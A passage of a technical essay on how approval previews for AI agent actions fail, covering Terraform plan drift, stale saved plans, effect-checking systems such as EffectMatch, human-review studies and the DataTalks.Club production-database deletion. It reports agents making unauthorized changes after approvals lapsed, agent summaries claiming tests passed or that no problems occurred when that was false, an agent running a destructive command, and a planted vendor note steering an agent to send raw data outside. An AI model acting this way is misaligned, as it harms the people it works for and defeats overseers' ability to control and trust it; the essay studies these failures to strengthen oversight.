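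Cordon can also leave the final decision to an approver. The researchers timed the 45 tasks with every request approved automatically. Cordon made 45 approval requests, and the average task took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. If a person had to answer, the wait would depend mostly on how quickly they responded.

Cordon's queue covers only the actions that pass through it in a form it supports. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon either rejects it or records that it acted outside Cordon's control. Shell commands normally have no network access. If a tool has declared that it needs the network, Cordon lets it contact a list of allowed sites through a proxy and records the traffic. A request to an allowed site would presumably leave while the command was running, before the commit. If the payment provider were on that list, `refund.py` could make the payment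 before anyone had approved it. The company could avoid this by giving the agent a separate refund tool that Cordon can queue.

### Stating what the preview did not simulate

Some effects will remain unknown whichever method a team uses, so the preview should list them. Caper's report keeps its markers for simulated replies and its notes on uncertainties even when it has to drop other details to save space. For the refund, a preview that combined a trial run with a simulated provider and a queued email might look like this:

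```
Observed
  order 7315: "paid" -> "refunded"
  customer 4182: loyalty points 640 -> 560

Simulated
  payment provider: refund of $80.00 to customer 4182
  reply "accepted" supplied by the harness

Waiting to be sent
  email to customer 4182: "Your $80.00 is on its way"

Not known
  whether the provider will accept the refund
  what other programs will do when the order changes
```

Without the last two lines, an approver could easily assume the preview is complete. The list has to be specific, because a general warning that external effects may occur would apply to nearly every command with network access, and approvers would soon learn to skip it.

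A list of unknowns may also make an approver too cautious, as predicted effects may have done in Wu and colleagues' tests. An approver that blocked a refund whenever the payment provider might refuse it would block every refund. The company needs to decide in advance which unknowns are acceptable. For refunds under $100, it might accept not knowing whether the provider will refuse, because a refusal does little harm and an employee can deal with it.

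The approver has to judge the payment itself from the text of the request. This is less of a problem than it was with `make clean`, because a complete refund request names the order, the customer and the amount. The approver can compare these with what the employee asked for if the harness holds the request until the approver answers.

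## Whether a preview still holds when the action is carried out

Suppose a user asks an agent to add an alert for a full disk. At 10:00, the agent's Terraform plan lists one change, the new alert, and the harness sends the plan to an approver. At 10:30, the company's website slows down, and an engineer enlarges the web server from medium to large in the cloud provider's web console. At 11:00, the approver reads the plan and allows it. The agent then runs `terraform apply -auto-approve`, which computes a new plan and carries it out without asking for approval. The configuration still specifies a medium server, so Terraform adds the alert and also shrinks the server back to medium.

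The plan was accurate at 10:00, but by 11:00 it no longer described what the command would do. The approver couldn't have known this from reading the plan.

### How drift arises

The engineer's change caused drift, a difference between a system's recorded and actual state. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* draws on interviews with a major cloud provider to explain why engineers make such changes. During an outage, they need a fix immediately. When they tune performance, they may try several settings, and clicking a button is quicker than editing and deploying code for each one. They also turn on extra logging or temporary dashboards to investigate a fault. These changes are legitimate, but they cause drift if nobody copies them into the configuration.

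If the engineer had enlarged the server at 9:30, the plan would have listed the return to medium beside the new alert, and the approver could have objected. A plan can't show what will happen to a resource that somebody created outside Terraform, because Terraform has no record of it. For example, if an engineer adds two servers to a network by hand, a plan to delete the network won't mention them.

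Terraform may also leave out some of the drift it finds. According to IBM, newer versions print the note "Objects have changed outside of Terraform" only if the outside change relates to something Terraform proposes to modify. Users had complained that the full list wasn't useful, according to *How does the remote state file get used*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum. A refresh-only plan, which updates Terraform's record and proposes no changes to the infrastructure, still shows everything Terraform detected. A harness could run a refresh-only plan before the normal plan and show the approver both.

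The reconciliation paper's system, NSync, tries to reduce drift by reading the cloud provider's log of changes, working out what the engineers intended and having an agent update the configuration to match. Across 372 invented cases of drift in five real projects, at least one of three attempts was correct 97% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. A single attempt was correct about 80% of the time, so somebody should still review these updates. NSync also can't help with a change that an engineer makes while the approver is deciding.

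### When Terraform's record is wrong or missing

A plan can be wrong from the start if Terraform's record is wrong. In a tutorial, HashiCorp creates a server in one AWS region and then points Terraform at another. Terraform looks for the server in the wrong region, doesn't find it and reports that somebody has deleted it. If the user accepted that report, Terraform would remove a server that was still running from its record, and a later plan would propose creating a second one.

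Missing permissions can cause the same kind of mistake. HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise* describes plans that list existing resources for creation because the provider plug-in couldn't read them.

The record can also be missing. An agent might start work in a fresh copy of a project that contains the configuration but not the state file. Terraform then has no link between the configuration and the live systems, so it plans to create everything again. Some of these attempts will fail because a name is already in use, and others may create duplicate servers that the owner also has to pay for.

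Such a plan passes a rule that searches for deletions, because it only adds resources. An approver can catch the mistake by comparing the number of additions with the request. If the user asked for one alert and the plan adds 40 resources, the record is probably missing. Terraform keeps a backup of the state file by default, according to HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, but the backup doesn't help if it stayed on another computer.

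### Results that depend on the real run

An action's results can differ from its preview even if nobody changes the system after the preview and the record is correct. In a Terraform plan, one value marked `(known after apply)` can make other parts of the plan uncertain. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* explains how this produces planned updates that never happen. Suppose ten servers use an image that Terraform looks up, and the lookup has to wait for another change in the same plan. The lookup's result is unknown during planning, so Terraform lists possible updates to all ten servers. If the lookup returns the same image as before during the apply, Terraform doesn't update the servers. Blocking the plan because of those updates would have been a false block.

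The cloud service can also reject a change that Terraform planned. The company may have reached its limit on servers, or another customer may have taken a name that has to be unique. A rejection does little harm if it stops the first change, but it can do much more halfway through a replacement. If Terraform deletes the old database and the service then refuses to create the new one, the company has no database, although the approved plan listed both steps.

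A command may also depend on the date or on chance. A script that deletes files older than 30 days will delete more files on Monday than it did in a trial run on Friday. A script that gives a discount to five random customers will choose a different five each time. Both scripts work as intended, but a reviewer can't tell from an earlier run's list which files or customers a later run will affect. Hostile code may also behave differently in a preview than in the real run.

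### Approving a saved plan

Terraform can separate the approver's decision from the apply in either of two ways. In the example at the start, the agent used the first:

```
terraform plan                   # the approver reads this plan
terraform apply -auto-approve    # Terraform computes and carries out a new plan
```

The second way saves the plan in a file and gives that file to Terraform:

```
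terraform plan -out=tfplan       # the approver reads this plan
terraform apply tfplan           # Terraform carries out the saved plan
```

HashiCorp calls the first kind of plan speculative because it isn't meant to be carried out. Without `-auto-approve`, Terraform would show the new plan and wait for approval, giving a person another chance to notice the smaller server. An agent that works unattended is likely to skip that approval step.

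If Terraform had applied the saved plan at 11:00, it would have added the alert and left the server at its new size, because the plan contained no change to the server. Terraform wouldn't have shrunk the server until somebody approved another plan.

Before Terraform applies a saved plan, it checks whether its own record has changed. A user named apparentlymart explains this check in kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, another thread on HashiCorp's forum. Each snapshot of the record has a `lineage`, which identifies the series it belongs to, and a `serial`, a number that increases with each new snapshot. The plan file contains both values from the snapshot Terraform used to make the plan. If either differs from the latest snapshot, Terraform refuses to apply the plan.

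Terraform also checks the versions of its plug-ins. In Satish B's *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file)* (2026), an automated pipeline got an error because it tried to apply a plan with a different selection of dependencies from the one used to create it.

These checks cover less than the word "stale" suggests, because Terraform compares records and doesn't look at the live systems again.

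| What changed after the approver read the plan | Does Terraform refuse the saved plan? |
|---|---|
| Another Terraform run changed the record | Yes |
| The selection of plug-in versions changed | Yes |
| An engineer resized a server on the cloud service's website | No |
| Customers added records to a database that the plan deletes | No |
| The agent rewrote a script that the configuration runs | No |

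The case in the fourth row can be the most damaging. Suppose the approver agrees on Friday to delete an empty test database, and a colleague starts using it for real orders over the weekend. The saved plan fixes the list of changes but not their consequences, so on Monday Terraform carries out exactly the deletion the approver saw and destroys two days of orders.

The checks can also reject a plan that is still good. Any new snapshot makes every earlier plan from that record stale, even if it concerns an unrelated resource. If five agents share one record and each has a plan waiting for approval, the first apply that changes anything forces the other four to plan again. A harness could limit the interruptions by comparing the new plan with the approved one and asking the approver again only if they differ.

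Locking the record doesn't solve the problem in practice. Terraform normally locks it while planning or applying, so that two runs can't change it at once, but doesn't keep the lock while a plan awaits approval. Keeping the lock during that wait would delay other people's work, as an open database transaction does, and still wouldn't stop an engineer from resizing a server on the cloud service's website.

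### When the agent changes the command after approval

An approval covers the action the approver saw. If an agent gets permission to run `python3 refund.py 7315` and then changes the order number to 7351, the preview was for another customer's order, so the approval no longer applies. This is true even if the agent is correcting a typo, because only a new preview can show what the corrected command would do.

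A harness can catch a changed order number by comparing the two commands. If the agent edits `refund.py` instead, the change is harder to notice because the command stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval failures that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In five of them, an approval survived a change such as a rewritten script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something beyond what the approval covered.

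One remedy is for the harness to store a hash of each relevant file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes when the contents do. A trial run can help identify these files by revealing which ones the command read. The harness can then hash them again just before the real run and ask for a new approval if any hash has changed.

Similarly, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends tying each review to the exact action, and *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that, before an action runs, compares it with the current state of its target and uses up a one-time permission.

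An agent told to stop if the situation changes may still carry on, especially if it isn't notified of the change. Santos-Grueiro tested this with agents that prepared and made changes to records on several services. Their instructions allowed them to change records only while the approval and its conditions still held, and during the task the approval or one of the conditions changed. Without a notice that this had happened, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. The count for the open model Gemma 4 31B fell only from 34 to 10.

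The agents' tools couldn't reveal every change, but GPT-5.6 Sol made eight unauthorized changes even in the 14 runs where the tools could have revealed the change. A notice helps only if it reaches the agent in time, so Santos-Grueiro puts the final check in the service that makes the change. The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

The service also has to check that the approval still in force is for the current state. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves a change to that version but then withdraws the second approval. A program might check separately whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval matches the current version. The first check would find the approval for version 7 and the second would find the withdrawn one, so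 both would pass even though there is no valid approval for version 8.

### EffectMatch and the invoice

Most previews come before approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that reverses this order. An application first specifies which lasting changes it accepts, and EffectMatch then compares them with what the agent's command actually does.

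In one example, an agent should change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". Three things can go wrong after the application approves this change. The company may put the vendor on a blocklist before the command runs. A database trigger may add a notification that nobody approved. If the task involves a payment, the provider may receive the request but its reply may get lost, and a second attempt would then pay twice.

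When the invoice is in a database that can hold changes back, EffectMatch works as follows:

1. It ties the approval to the current state of the task and to one execution. If the vendor is now on the blocklist, the old approval is void.
2. It marks the approval as used before the command can change anything, so neither a second worker nor a retry can use it again.
3. It checks that it can observe or block every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it finds a route that it can't classify, it doesn't run the command.
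4. It runs the command in an open transaction and records every write, including writes by triggers.
5. It compares the recorded changes with the approved ones.
6. If they match, it checks the transaction again and commits it. Otherwise it rolls back.

Step 1 works only if someone included the vendor's status in the state that EffectMatch checks. A fact that the team left out can change without voiding the approval.

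The comparison uses two multisets, collections in which order doesn't matter but repeats count. A contains the approved changes and E the changes that EffectMatch observed. With the unwanted notification, they look like this:

```
A = { invoice 4711: pending -> paid }
E = { invoice 4711: pending -> paid,  insert notification for 4711 }
```

EffectMatch then reaches one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | In the example |
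|---|---|---|
| Exact | E is complete and equals A | The invoice becomes "paid" and nothing else changes |
| Diverged | E is complete and differs from A | The trigger also adds a notification |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch can't establish that E is complete | The payment provider's reply is lost |

In the diverged case, EffectMatch rolls back both writes, so the invoice stays "pending". It also saves the decision, because the command reported success and a later task might otherwise start reconciling an unpaid invoice.

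EffectMatch can't hold back a payment this way. If it controls the only route to the provider, it can write the request itself from the approved outcome, so the agent can't add anything. It reads the result afterward. If the result is wrong or unknown, it stops the tasks that depend on the payment, but it can't return the money. In a test on GitHub, it detected a changed title and blocked the next step in all 40 attempts, but the wrong title stayed in place.

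### How EffectMatch performed

Zhang and colleagues first tested EffectMatch on 12 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, whose approved outcomes they had written in advance. They introduced four kinds of fault into each task by omitting a write, repeating one, altering a value or changing an extra field. In nine of the 48 combinations of task and fault, repeating a write made no difference to the result. The other 39 ended in a wrong state. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three runs, and it committed the harmless repeats.

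A simpler safeguard, which canceled a task whenever a tool reported an error, accepted all 39 wrong results and blocked 12 of the 27 runs in which the repeated write was harmless. These faults usually produced no error message, and some runs that did produce one still ended with a correct result.

The researchers then tested EffectMatch on 206 public tasks, running each three times. It committed all 618 correct runs and none of the wrong results caused by omitted or repeated writes. Without a check, omitted writes led to 354 wrong results and repeated writes to 138. But the approved outcomes for these tasks came from saved successful runs, which a company would not have when asking an agent to do something for the first time.

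The perfect scores mainly show that EffectMatch carries out the comparison correctly, since a program that has the right expected outcome and a complete list of changes should detect any difference between them. Getting those two inputs is harder than comparing them. The researchers also chose the faults themselves, and their database setup supports only a restricted set of commands, triggers and functions.

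### Who writes the approved outcome

The task owner or the company's application has to supply the approved outcome. If the agent wrote it after misunderstanding the request, it would make the same mistake in both the approved outcome and the action, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

One of the 12 tasks shows how much the writer has to specify. A customer asks to cancel whatever is still cancellable in an order that contains a delivered phone and an unshipped phone case. In the approved outcome, the case becomes "cancelled", 35 is refunded through the order's split payment method, the order becomes "partially cancelled", and nothing else changes, including the phone. An approval that said only "cancel the order" would have left all of these details open. When the researchers raised the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected it.

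The researchers wrote such specifications by hand, with separate calculations for the business rules. A company could use one cancellation rule to produce the approved outcome for many orders. But it would have to write that rule twice, once in the tool that cancels orders and once in the program that checks the tool, and update both whenever the policy changed.

Whoever writes the approved outcome also has to know the action's legitimate side effects. If the company's database is supposed to add a notification for every paid invoice and the approved outcome omits that notification, EffectMatch will reject every payment.

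This makes EffectMatch better suited to routine business tasks than to most programming. Nobody can list the exact file changes that will fix a bug before finding the fix. A programmer could approve a looser outcome, such as the agent changing nothing outside `src/`, but then the comparison does little to show whether the changes inside `src/` are right.

The added computing time is small. In 18 tasks, EffectMatch typically added about a millisecond, although this made very short operations take about four times as long. In PostgreSQL, checking for unobserved routes raised the median time of an operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. Writing and maintaining the outcomes would probably cost a company far more than the extra computing.

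### Committing the run that was checked

A preview can't differ from the real run if they are the same run. EffectMatch commits the same database transaction that it checked, and Caper keeps the container in which the approved command ran. If a script chose five random customers during Caper's trial run, the same five remain chosen after approval. According to Wu and colleagues, a tool that depends on time, randomness or its environment may behave differently when it runs again, so a later run needs its own approval.

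The system must also make sure that nobody replaces the checked result before the commit. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an invoice stored in a file. After EffectMatch checked a version marked "paid", the researchers substituted one marked "cancelled". EffectMatch refused the substitute in all 20 attempts. When they removed the part that ties the permission to a particular result, the system committed the wrong version every time.

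| Design | What the approver accepts | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative Terraform plan | A list of changes | Terraform computes a new list and carries it out |
| Saved Terraform plan | A list of changes | Terraform carries out that list |
| Kubernetes dry run | The finished object | The server processes the request again |
| Caper | The effects of a completed run | Caper keeps the result of that run |
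| EffectMatch, with a database | The changes that a run may make | EffectMatch runs the command and commits only a matching result |

EffectMatch also avoids much of the locking problem that arises when a person reviews an open transaction. It locks the tables it watches after the approver has decided, so the locks last only while a program runs the command and compares the changes.

Keeping a finished result without locks risks overwriting later changes to the originals. Suppose an agent reformats a folder of documents in a separate copy on Friday, and the user approves the result on Monday. If a colleague has corrected one of the originals in the meantime, copying Friday's version over it would erase the correction. The harness can compare the originals with the versions the agent started from and hold back any document that has changed. The agent then has to reformat that document again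 and the user has to approve the new version.

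## Whether people read and understand the preview

An accurate, current preview doesn't help if the approver reads it too late or not at all. Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform at DataTalks.Club, his online community for people who work with data. On 26 February 2026, while he was supervising Claude Code, it deleted the live systems behind his course platform, including 2.5 years of students' work. He described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata, and in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

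### The DataTalks.Club loss

Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS. He added it to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He had also just changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one.

Grigorev was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts. The agent ran a Terraform plan, which listed about a hundred resources to create, though he expected five or six. While he was still wondering why, the agent started applying the changes. He stopped it and learned that Terraform had no record of the existing systems and was building everything again. By then it had created some duplicates.

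Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and told the agent about it. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described production. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, as "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates through the AWS command line. He let the agent run the command, which deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of production.

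The automated backups disappeared with the database. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and the support staff found a copy that he couldn't see. AWS restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion.

| Step | What a preview showed or could have shown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First apply | About 100 new resources for one small website | Grigorev noticed the number once the apply was under way |
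| Removing duplicates | The name of each resource to delete | He asked for a list, and the agent reported that it was deleting the duplicates |
| Unpacking the archive | A new state file in place of the current one | He didn't notice the change |
| `terraform destroy` | The production database among the deletions | He let the command run, believing that it covered only duplicates |

A pause before the first apply would probably have been enough to catch the mistake, because Grigorev understood at once that a hundred resources was wrong. Catching the mistake before the destroy depended on someone reading the list of resources to be deleted, and Grigorev doesn't mention anyone doing so. A production database in a list of supposed duplicates would have been hard to misunderstand. The swapped state file was easier to miss, because a Terraform plan shows changes to cloud resources, not to Terraform's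 own files.

Even a careful reader of the destroy plan might not have expected to lose the backups. Grigorev told Rootly he hadn't known that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its automated backups.

### Reviewing every plan

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

The objection is that this gives up much of what makes an agent useful. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it pointed out that a user who must approve every file write and command can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who runs three or four sessions at once and doesn't want to "click approve all the time". Grigorev himself told Rootly that he doesn't want to go back to working by hand.

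Grigorev's rule is less of a burden if it covers only infrastructure, where changes are fairly rare and one approval can affect everything a company runs. Kai also reviews each action when the work touches other teams, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But the rule depends on Grigorev's judgment, and he let the destroy command run and says he is still overconfident in his Terraform skills. So he has added deletion protection and backups that Terraform doesn't control.

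### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in its engineering post on auto mode that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its later figure is 97%. The post describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose a user gets 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them, and someone who approves everything without reading would approve 100%. A user who refused 70 harmless requests and allowed all five harmful ones would approve 93%. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests were harmful and how many of the harmful ones users approved.

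In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so the later group could have been less careful from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

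Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Automatic approval also played a part in many of the incidents in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

People who turn off prompts may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Grigorev supervised by interrupting when he stopped the first apply. A person has time to interrupt a task that takes an hour, but not a deletion that takes seconds.

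*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A harness that created a permanent allow rule after ten approvals could therefore keep allowing an action that the user had approved out of fatigue.

### Controlled studies of human review

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested whether people make better decisions when the approval screen contains more information. In one example, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

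Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
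| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped considerably, but the log more than doubled the time per decision compared with the short description. Reorganizing the same facts may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. People also refused slightly more harmless requests as the screens became fuller.

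Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests were malicious, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. Someone who sees one harmful request a month would probably be less alert.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient, data or amount involved.

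People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive actions. They spent 142 seconds in total on their decisions, about eight seconds per action. Of these 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 7 let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since a call to the airport could be welcome even if nobody requested it. The study therefore measures whether people kept the agent to its task, which isn't quite the same as whether they read the prompt.

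People also miss problems when they review finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

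Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. More skilled Python programmers did better, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants readily noticed the problem when a check failed visibly, but that alertness may not have lasted. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

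A message that a plan or dry run succeeded could mislead an approver the way the passing checks did. Marking a deletion prominently might work more like a failed check, although Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test this.

None of these studies used an infrastructure plan, and no published controlled study appears to have measured how well people review one. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited the steps that a language model agent proposed for everyday tasks such as organizing a trip, whereas a tool like Terraform computes the changes in its plan. A Terraform plan may be easier to judge because it names each resource, or harder because the reader needs to know what each resource does.

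### How to lay out a preview

Most approval prompts do little to help people understand the preview. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. More informative formats, such as a comparison of old and new text, mostly accompany file edits, where the approver could already see the change.

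Here is how a harness might have presented the destroy command to Grigorev. The names and numbers are invented.

```
You asked: delete only the duplicates, don't touch production

DELETES 40 RESOURCES
38 of them existed before tonight's apply

  database       course-platform      and its automated backups
  network        main
  load balancer  courses
  load balancer  courses-test
  34 more        [show all]

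2 of them were created tonight        [show]

Not known
  whether a backup exists outside AWS
```

The deletions come first because a reader may stop after a few lines. In the earlier plan with the disk alert and the encrypted database, the lost database was the last of three entries. In a plan with a hundred entries, it could be several screens down.

A count helps when the approver has an expectation to compare it with, as Grigorev did with the hundred new resources, but the preview still needs to name the items counted. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer, which is why the example mentions the backups.

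The user's own words appear at the top so that the approver can compare the effect with the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends quoting the original restriction exactly instead of relying on the reviewer's memory. The harness could use its record of the earlier apply to separate old resources from new ones. Many requests, such as "tidy up the project", allow no such simple comparison, so a person or a model would have to judge which changes go too far.

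As in the refund preview, the last part lists what is unknown, here whether a separate backup exists.

Researchers have tested few of these choices separately. The consequence-based screen combined several design changes, so it is unclear which of them helped, and no study described here compared different orders for listing an agent's changes. Prominent warnings become less effective if every plan has them, even plans that only delete scratch files.

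A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of an agent's actions. A redesigned display increased their confidence, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suggest that its green checkmarks may have contributed, since some of them appeared next to requirements the agent hadn't met. Designers should therefore be cautious about labeling an action in a preview as matching the request.

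Any summary can be wrong, so the approver needs a way to check it. In a separate test, the program behind the consequence-based screen detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. Each statement on the screen links to the recorded events that support it. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they used the log or the screen.

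### The acting agent's own summary

The agent's own summary is the easiest to produce, and many developers rely on it when a task ends. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

Much of this omission is unavoidable, and even desirable. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims, and readers don't need a sentence about every file the agent opened. But the agent chooses what to leave out, and if it doesn't recognize a deletion as a mistake, it has no reason to mention the deletion.

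In some reports, the agent claimed results that none of its actions supported. In one, it wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it claimed to have pushed its changes to the remote server, but the log contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common such claims are, because they checked for them with a model whose judgments agreed poorly with a human reader's. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

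The reports were also more likely to resemble the agent's original plan when the agent had departed from it. This matters most to a reviewer who approved the plan and wants to know whether the agent followed it. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had announced. Developers were no more likely to correct the work later when the agent had departed from its plan, so many of these changes were presumably sensible. But approving an agent's written plan gives little control over its actions unless the harness enforces the plan.

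The harness should build the list of effects from the tool's output or its own records. The agent's explanation can appear beside the list, since it may add information. Claude gave Grigorev good advice when it told him to keep the two projects separate and when it explained the hundred new resources. Its argument for `terraform destroy` was also reasonable as a choice of method, but didn't identify the resources the command would delete.

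Attackers can also exploit trust in such summaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks meant to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### One review instead of many prompts

Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS offers a review at the end of the session as an alternative to frequent prompts. The review shows the net result, so it omits temporary files that the agent created and later deleted. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS matched the usual success rate of 99% and needed fewer interactions with the user.

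A single review also lets the user see changes together. A user who gets one prompt for copying rows into a file and another for sending the file may find both acceptable, but a combined view can show that the raw invoices would be sent outside the company.

But people don't necessarily decide more carefully when they have fewer decisions to make. Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. When prompted about an excessive action, these participants approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on each action individually. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

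*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates approval fatigue, with each prompt making the user more likely to approve the next. Reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The strength of the fatigue was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how much real users would benefit.

A final review can also be tiring, because the list of changes may cover hundreds of files after an hour of work. The user also has a strong incentive to accept a result that appears to work. Caper's effects reports are short, but each covers only one command. Grouping the session's changes by task and listing deletions first would help, though the user might still need to open individual files.

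The harness can leave an action for a final review only if it can hold the action back until then. In Grigorev's session, edits to the new website's files could have waited for that review. The Terraform apply and destroy each needed a decision before they ran, because Terraform changes live systems immediately and a review at the end of the evening would have come after the database was deleted.
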